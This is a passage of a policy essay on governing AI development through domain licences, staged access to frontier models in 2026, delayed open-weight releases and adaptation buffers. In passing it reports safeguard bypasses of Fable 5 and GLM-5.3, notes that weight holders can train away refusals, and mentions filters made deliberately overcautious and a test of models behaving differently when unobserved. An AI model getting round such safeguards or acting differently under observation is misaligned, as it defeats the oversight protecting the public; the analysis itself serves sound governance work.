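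That help may soon matter less. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given feature, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. OpenAI, quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), says the model matched or outperformed specialised models on many design tasks. The designs could still do worse in laboratory tests.

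General models can also use narrow ones, or rebuild them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an earlier OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters turned off. That model excelled at running protein-design workflows and at reproducing biological AI tools from published work. If an exclusive project held back a narrow tool but published a paper about it, outsiders with a good general model might be able to copy it. Publishing the tool has a drawback too, because it would make every general model that can run it more capable in biology.

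### What a domain licence would define

To open development of narrow systems first, a project would have to license developers to work in a domain and define that domain in the licence. The definition could be based on training data, compute, permitted uses or tested abilities.

Training data is the easiest of these to inspect in advance. Under MIRI's draft, developers would already have to show inspectors all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. A licence could then use categories like those in *ViroBench* (2026), a viral genomics benchmark that groups genome models by whether they trained on diverse viruses, only phages or no viruses. But the licence would not reflect changes made to the model after training ended. Excluding viral data would also make models less useful to people who design vaccines against viruses.

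Compute once separated narrow models from general ones fairly well. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model of 2023. Narrow models have grown since. Hugging Face's *ESMC 6B* page gives 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP for a model trained on protein sequences, about 24 times the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Evo 2 is larger still. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each unit of data, and the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion units:

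6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was about a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4 and more than twice MIRI's upper limit, so the model would have needed an exemption. Officials can use compute to choose which models to examine, but not to determine whether a model is narrow.

A licence could instead limit what people do with the model, for example by allowing cancer research and forbidding work on toxins. This is practical while the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI says it can reserve the most sensitive biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders even when the model is broadly available. Once others have the weights, the limit depends on their promise to follow it, like India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully.

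Tested abilities come closest to what governments care about, but the tests are new. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several that OpenAI ran on its latest general model. One asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using unpublished results so that it cannot have seen the answers. With only 21 results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 86 per cent, which is a poor basis for granting or refusing a licence. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, but a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

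The licence should probably depend on a model's tested abilities. The data and compute used to train a model would determine whether it must be tested, and the licence would also set permitted uses as a condition. Testers would run one set of tests outside the model's domain to check whether it is narrow, and another within the domain to check whether it is hazardous. A weather model might pass both. A model of human viruses might easily pass the first but fail the second, in which case it should stay restricted however narrow it is.

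### A protein model that gains language and planning

Suppose a company holds a licence for a model that takes a protein sequence and predicts the protein's shape and function. Over several years the company adds to it:

| What the system can do | Status |
|---|---|
| Predict a protein's shape and function | Narrow, if it passes the hazard tests for its domain |
| Attach standard labels and explanations to its predictions | Narrow |
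| Take requests and reason in ordinary language, through a general language model | General |
| Break a goal into steps, write code and choose experiments | General, with added tests of autonomy |
| Order materials and run laboratory equipment | General, with a person approving each order |

Developers have already built systems that belong in the third row. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* joins a protein model to Qwen3, an open-weight language model, and writes out step-by-step reasoning about what a protein does. *AMix-2* (2026) handles protein sequences and ordinary language within a single model, so an inspector could not remove the language part and license the rest. Developers can also start with a general model, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4b micro, a protein-engineering model, from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o.

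The system should lose its narrow status in the third row, when it gains a language model that can work outside protein science. Although planning raises the fear of losing control, the change in status should not wait until the system can plan. Once a model reasons in ordinary language and writes code, users can often add planning with outside software that breaks a goal into steps and gives them to the model one at a time. This requires no training, so no inspector would see it happen. Language also lets people who know little biology use the system.

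A rule based on compute could easily miss the step of joining a protein model to a language model. Suppose the protein model took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the language model took 5 × 10^24 and joining them took another 5 × 10^21. If officials counted only the new training, the joint system would fall below MIRI's 10^22 threshold and nobody would examine it. If they counted all three, the total would be about 5.2 × 10^24, five times MIRI's upper limit. Aguirre would count all three, plus the compute of any larger model that had produced training data for the new one.

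This would reclassify useful research assistants built from language models already available to everyone, and scientists could reasonably object. But losing narrow status need not mean a ban. The assistants would face the same limit as any other general model, such as the 30-hour time horizon in the earlier example, and today's would probably fall well below it. To spare small laboratories the expense, officials could waive the general tests when a developer used a language model that had already passed them. They should still repeat the hazard tests, because the combined system may be able to do things that neither part could do alone. OpenAI already tests a specialised model this broadly. Its safety document for GPT-Rosalind-6 covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology.

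The company could also avoid the rule by selling the protein model under its narrow licence and letting customers connect it to a general model themselves. Each product would stay within its own limits. If the protein model runs on the company's computers, the licence could require the company to check which outside systems connect to it. If customers download the weights, officials would have to test the protein model together with the best general model available, and repeat the test whenever a much better one appeared.

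## American controls on frontier models in 2026: vetted parties first

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, was too dangerous to offer to everyone, so it chose which customers could use it. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and criminals could have used it to break into computer systems. By the end of June the American government was helping to decide who could use the strongest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

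| Date in 2026 | Change | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds partners in more than 15 countries | About 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version of the new Mythos 5 | The public |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
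| 26 June | The government lets some Mythos 5 users back, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Selected American organisations for Mythos 5, about 20 companies for GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

### Widening access to Mythos

Anthropic's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and the company set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. They used the model through hosted services, so they did not receive the weights.

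These partners soon found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new partners, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

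The purpose was to give defenders a head start. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But by 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was already competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. On that measure, Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival lasted less than three months. Anthropic's partners were also now finding flaws faster than they could verify and repair them. Unlike a single company, an exclusive project without close rivals could wait until defenders had finished most of the repairs.

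Anthropic opened its next model differently. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. The public got a general system with the hazardous domains removed, which is almost the reverse of opening narrow systems first. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. It deliberately made the filters overcautious, so they blocked many harmless requests.

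By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for the restricted models instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April prices. Anthropic keeps these customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The order does not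 limit how long the release may then stay restricted to those partners, and it states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the voluntary early reviews and list of trusted partners could turn into an expectation that companies comply. An article in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system without a basis in law.

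Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The department's letter took effect immediately and did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers.

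The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew an ability that people could easily get elsewhere.

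Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejected ordinary programming requests more often. It also made broader promises, including early access for government testers to its models and safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

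OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026) and gave officials their names, at the government's request but without being ordered to. OpenAI described this as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Twelve days later the government agreed to a broad launch.

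### What the government could recall

The withdrawal shows that a government can end hosted access to a model within hours, even one that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could not take back the answers and code that users had already received, or anything they had learned about getting around the safeguards, and it did not affect comparable models from other companies. The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the weights because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

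The order was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, because nobody had built a way to tell them apart. An exclusive project that might want to suspend a single customer or country would have to verify its users before it opened access. Anthropic's later verification programmes should make targeted suspensions easier for the restricted models, and the 30 days of stored data would let investigators review what a suspended customer had done.

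### Approval without published rules

Some people who disagree about much else in AI policy have described the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, says the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but objects that outsiders can't tell whether it was legitimate. The Defense Department had been disputing the military use of Anthropic's models with the company for months, and had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. A government with secret criteria could use them to punish a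 critic or to help a company in which the president's family had invested.

The administration finished the framework for the June order in early August and briefed a select group of companies on it, but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

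Keeping all of this secret is hard to defend. Test questions have to stay confidential, or developers will train their models on them, but developers can know they face a test without knowing the questions. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when a review applies to them.

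### Vetting developers instead of releases

All these measures governed who could use a finished model and when its developer could release it, but none required a developer to qualify before training one. As Anthropic described it, the June order did not stop the company from training a stronger successor, or its American employees from using Mythos 5 while customers could not. Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. He wants the National Security Agency to consider those internal models too.

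A staged opening would have to start earlier, because the dangerous step could be the training itself or the use of a new model to build the next one. The exclusive project would have to decide whether to trust an organisation with abilities that do not exist yet. A company's past releases could tell the project something, but it would also need to know how the company guards its weights, who controls the company and what the company does when something goes wrong.

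Amodei's proposals for American legislation cover part of this. He lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whom his earlier essay described as outsiders with employee-like access. The September accord between the White House and the AI companies recommends similar steps. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord's signatories accepted four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering making them binding.

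Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the plan but objects to its premise. He thinks Amodei has to assume that a well-run company can make the risks acceptably small, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The same objection applies to licensing developers. Vetting can identify the most careful applicant, but even that applicant won't know how to control a model above some capability level if nobody does. Licensed developers would therefore still need a capability limit, higher than everyone else's but below the level the exclusive project had shown it could handle.

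### A first tier of licensed developers

A first licence could have six requirements. The details below are illustrative.

| Requirement | What the applicant has to show | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | A team imitating a well-funded state fails to copy the weights in a three-month exercise | A theft, or failure in a repeat exercise |
| Safety record | Two years of risk reports that match its internal records | A concealed test result |
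| Resident inspectors | Inspectors have offices, accounts on internal systems and the right to question staff in private | Obstruction |
| Ownership | Everyone who owns more than 5 per cent or can appoint a director is named | An undisclosed change of control |
| Liability | It has insurance or a bond for harm to others | Lapsed cover |
| Incident reporting | It reports staged incidents within 72 hours | A late or false report |

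Securing model weights should come first, because anyone who steals them can ignore the other conditions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers and asks developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their risk reports.

Resident inspectors would resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators but have more power. Evaluators whom the company can dismiss, or who need its permission to publish, may be unable to do much about a problem they find. Inspectors should therefore report to the treaty's governing body, which would pay them and move them between companies every year or two so that they don't become too loyal to one. They should not work for the exclusive project, because it would be competing with the companies it had licensed and its staff would be reading those companies' research.

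Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says companies should be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough. Liability also restrains companies unequally. Anthropic's latest valuation in June was more than $900 billion, so it had a great deal to lose in court. A start-up worth $1 billion would go bankrupt long before paying a $50 billion claim. Compulsory insurance would reduce the difference but make it more expensive for small companies to enter the market.

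A law on incident reporting could draw on proposals from Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, who says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for compulsory ones, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. A common severity scale would also help. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass of a model's safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is correct, that bypass would have scored low on the first point. With such a scale in the licence, officials could have had the bypass fixed without suspending the whole model.

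### Admitting the second group

A year without a serious incident in the first group would be a weak test for admitting more developers, because the group is so small. If five companies each have the same chance of a serious incident in a year, and none of them has one, that chance could still be as high as 45 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). A second year without one would only lower that upper limit to 26 per cent.

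Staged incidents would give officials more evidence. Suppose inspectors secretly plant six problems at each of the five companies, such as a suspicious data transfer or a model that behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. If the companies detect and report all 30, they probably miss fewer than one in ten problems of that kind. They might still miss other kinds, so inspectors should also study near misses and incidents that outsiders discover first. In June the warning about Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, although Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with two governments and several outside organisations.

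A workable rule might open applications twelve months after the first licences, provided that inspectors had completed a full year at every company and no one had stolen any weights. Every applicant that met the published requirements would get a licence, up to the number the inspectors could supervise. The project would also keep the first group's capability limit unchanged until it had decided on the second group's applications. Delay would then hold back the licensed companies too, so they would want the process to run on time. They might also push for quick approval of weak applicants, so the inspectors' findings should be public wherever security allows.

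### Incumbents and favoured countries

The main objection is that the first companies admitted would stay ahead. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can turn into a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from new ones. American policy in 2026 already gives this objection some support. Large companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to hear the details of the August framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Anthropic is also drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has invited others to join, but the largest companies will have written the first version.

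Countries can fall behind in the same way. Project Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries before the June order. When the export controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for the rest. If the exclusive project's members are mostly rich allies of the United States, as in Forethought's draft treaty, its first licences will probably go to companies in those countries.

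Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy, and there is little reason to open development without doing so. But published criteria do not help a company that understands the requirements and can't afford to meet them. Requiring a two-year safety record is a particular problem, since only existing developers have one. The project could let newcomers build a record below the reserved capability line, with inspectors present, and count those years in full. It could also rent out secure data centres, so that small companies would not have to build their own defences against foreign intelligence services. The project would then be renting to its future competitors, which is another reason for the inspectors to be independent of it.

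Appeals matter most when the government acts quickly. Anthropic had nothing specific to appeal against on 12 June because the letter gave no details. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An international version could let inspectors suspend a licence at once, require written reasons within two days and give an independent panel two weeks to confirm or lift the suspension. If the evidence was secret, the company could send a representative with a security clearance, much as American companies once obtained clearances to read reactor research. Two weeks is short, but the two sides in June settled the matter in only a little longer, without any procedure.

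Fixed admission dates would guard against endless delay, which is a risk of opening in stages. The project should have to decide on applications by those dates but remain free to reject them. If it rejected every applicant, it would have to publish what each one lacked and hold another round within a year. The date also matters because AI improves quickly. At the pace METR measured in November, a company free to develop for an extra year would increase its models' time horizon about tenfold. A common capability limit would prevent a gap of that size, but companies admitted early would still gain customers, revenue and experienced staff.

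Reserving places for countries outside the founding group is the hardest remedy to get right. If the project reserved licences for them and lowered its standards to fill them, the least secure developer would become the obvious target for theft. The project could more safely reserve inspectors, data-centre space and money for their applicants, while holding everyone to the same tests. Some of those governments would reasonably object that the founders wrote the tests. The project could give them seats on the appeals panel and a vote on any change to the criteria, starting with the first round of licences.

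## Open-weight models: releasing older generations

Licensing helps only the developers that apply and pass. An exclusive project could also publish the weights of its older models once it had newer ones. Small companies that could never host resident inspectors could then build on those models, but so could everyone who would have failed the licensing checks.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published the smallest of four versions first and the others at intervals of about three months.

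| 2019 | Version published (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI and several universities studied the versions already available. In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of model size. Readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's, which was a good reason to release it. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but thought this rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse.

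Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. For about the last ten weeks of its staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model similar to one people could already download. GPT-2 was also weak by today's standards, so we can infer little from its clean record about the risks of releasing a model that can break into computers.

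### Recent releases

Companies have since published weights after very different delays. OpenAI built gpt-oss as a new model instead of releasing an old one, so the delay in the table starts from o4-mini, the OpenAI model that gpt-oss roughly matched.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4½ months |
| xAI's Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
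| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | April 2025 (o4-mini) | August 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | August 2026 | 2 weeks |

Only Grok 2 was clearly an older generation when xAI published its weights, because the company had already launched Grok 4. xAI didn't announce Grok-1's successor until 11 days after publishing Grok-1.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent its two weeks testing and strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result is not surprising, because anyone who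 has a model's weights can usually train it to stop refusing requests.

### What a new developer gets

A published model gives a newcomer a base to train further at a fraction of the original cost. GLM-5.3 shows how much that later training can add. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "scaling post-training is all we did". Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, two months before its successor became a serious hacking tool. Outsiders therefore had much of what Z.ai started from, though few could have matched its training.

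The newcomer can also use distillation, which means training a different model to reproduce the old model's answers to a large number of questions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training this model on them twice would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which MIRI's inspectors would start monitoring.

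Distillation works through hosted access too, but the host can notice millions of systematic questions and close the account. With the weights, the developer can ask as many questions as its computing budget allows without anyone else knowing. It also learns more from each answer, because it can see the probability the model gave to every possible word, while a hosted model may return only the selected word. xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model to train other models, but xAI has no direct way of seeing whether anyone does.

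The third benefit is information about methods. The weights reveal a model's design, such as its number of layers and how it divides work among specialised parts, but not its training data or most of the training method. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include data and code. None of the 16 notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides enough information about its data to meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

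An exclusive project might have invented designs that outsiders have never seen. If its newest model still used the design or base of an older one, publishing the older weights would reveal part of the newest model. The project should therefore count generations by base model, which makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 a single generation.

### Why age is a poor measure of danger

People can find ways to do more with an old model even though its weights do not change. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list extra computing power, better tools, and special data and equipment as ways to raise a finished model's abilities. In one of their examples, a new way of combining many attempts let a model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase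 in training compute would have.

The underlying model still limits what any of this can achieve, and many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but argue that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve. That point matters more for a release decision, because a two-year-old model may never match the newest one but could still be improved enough to do a dangerous task that requires less capability than the newest model has.

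Old models may also be cheap to run, which allows an attacker more attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

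A model can also become less dangerous over time if defenders use that time well. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview for more than four months before Z.ai published a model with similar hacking abilities, and they used the time to look for flaws. But finding a flaw protects no one until users install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the repairs were for and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing each time. Early access for defenders could even make things worse for a while, because attackers can use every published repair to work out where the flaw is.

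### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with the first public closed models to reach the same scores on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

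The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds GLM-5.3 comparable to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for the best open models of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

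These delays reflect how long competitors take to catch up rather than a deliberate choice, because most open-weight developers publish their best model soon after finishing it. If a treaty held everyone else below a capability limit, the project would set the delay itself.

The price of a given capability is also falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

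The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Much of the decline comes from new, more efficient models, so the cost of running one set of old weights falls more slowly. During an exclusive phase, the project would make many of those new models itself and could decide whether outsiders got them.

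### Twelve months or a harm test

Suppose the project has to choose between two rules. Under the first, it publishes every model 12 months after training ends. Under the second, it gives defenders hosted access immediately, then waits until they have fixed the serious flaws the model can find and users have installed the fixes. Testers then spend two months trying to cause harm with the model, and the project publishes it only if they fail. The numbers below are invented.

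| Model | Fixed delay | Repairs and harm test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant with no serious hazard | Month 12 | Month 2 |
| Finds 12,000 serious flaws; users get 1,500 repairs a month | Month 12 | Month 10 |
| Finds 12,000 serious flaws; users get 600 repairs a month | Month 12, with 4,800 flaws still open | Month 22 |
| Gives substantial help with a biological weapon | Month 12 | Not published |

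The fixed delay is too long for the first two models and too short for the others. A different fixed delay would not help much, because the right delay varies by model, from two months to no release at all.

The harm test would have to allow for what people might do with the weights later. OpenAI ran a test partly like this before it published gpt-oss. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. The project's testers should do the same, but spend far more than an attacker would. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, an attacker with $1,000 could do in two years what costs $169,000 today. That is probably too pessimistic for a single old model, but the project cannot get the weights back if it underestimates what attackers can do.

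OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss made attackers much more capable than other open models already did. That is a reasonable test for one company among many, since withholding a model achieves little when a similar one is available. But an exclusive project that used it would compare each release with its own previous one. If the test allowed each release to raise attackers' chances of success by a tenth, ten releases could multiply those chances by about 2.6 without any of them failing the test. The project should instead compare each model with what attackers could do before the first release.

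The fixed delay has a clear advantage because nobody can argue about whether 12 months have passed. The second rule gives the project another excuse to delay, and a few slow software companies could hold up a release for everyone. The project could therefore be required to publish any model after 24 months unless an independent panel identified a specific remaining danger. In the meantime, developers could train their own versions on the project's computers without receiving the weights.

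### Toner's adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that governments should plan around this kind of interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society would use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner presents this as "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading at all.

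Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define the aim more exactly as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check each order, which would help against biological attacks whichever model the attacker used.

Toner's argument is partly a case against an exclusive phase, which would need the controls she wants to avoid. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also stresses the burden of such controls. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But if governments had already accepted that burden to establish an exclusive phase, they could use the phase to lengthen the buffer.

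The main weakness of the idea today is that the buffer is too short. The months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders little time to work through their backlog of repairs. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that open models have made the argument over restricting access pointless. That goes too far, since defenders did find thousands of flaws first, but the article is right that one company cannot lengthen the buffer when its competitors decide when it ends.

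One of Toner's readers asked why society should have to adapt at the speed of AI if governments could agree to slow AI down. Slowing down would give defenders more time, and governments could do it while also helping society adapt. Another thought it might be impossible to return to non-proliferation after a technology has spread, which is a strong reason to hold back weights that might help with biological weapons. A third called the buffers unjust. In 2026 early access went mostly to large organisations in rich countries. Hospitals and water companies elsewhere ran some of the same software and had the same few months to install the fixes, usually with fewer staff.

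### Counting from a secret frontier

Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. This would be normal during an exclusive phase, because the project could keep its newest models secret for as long as it liked. Every delay would then depend on a date only the project knew.

Suppose the project finishes a model in January, announces it in September and publishes the weights the following January. It has kept to a 12-month delay, but outsiders have had only four months to prepare. Counting the delay from the announcement would give them the full 12 months, but the project could then postpone publication by not announcing the model. Similarly, if the rule were to release a model once a newer one exists, the project could delay the release by keeping the newer one secret.

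A fixed delay also hides how far outsiders are falling behind, because the project can publish on schedule while its lead grows. At METR's rate of tenfold annual growth, a year-old model would have about a tenth of the newest model's time horizon. If secret models helped the project work twice as fast, the year-old model would have only a hundredth.

Inspectors could record the day each training run ended and the finished model's test results, and give both to the treaty's governing body. Members would then know the size of the gap, even if the public did not. The repair period should start on the day defenders first get access, which the project should have to give them within perhaps three months of finishing a model.

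## Sharing safety tools first: nuclear weapon locks and AI evaluation software

A cautious project could share ways to test and guard AI before it published any model weights. The United States had a similar choice with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and Americans are safer if other countries' bombs have good locks. The American government explained its locks to the Soviet Union in the 1960s but refused to explain them to China in the 1990s.

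### Locks for other countries' weapons

In late 1960 a group from Congress and the weapons laboratories toured NATO bases in Europe. On one runway they saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a single young American sentry to stop anyone from taking off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The first PALs were little more than combination locks wired into the firing system.

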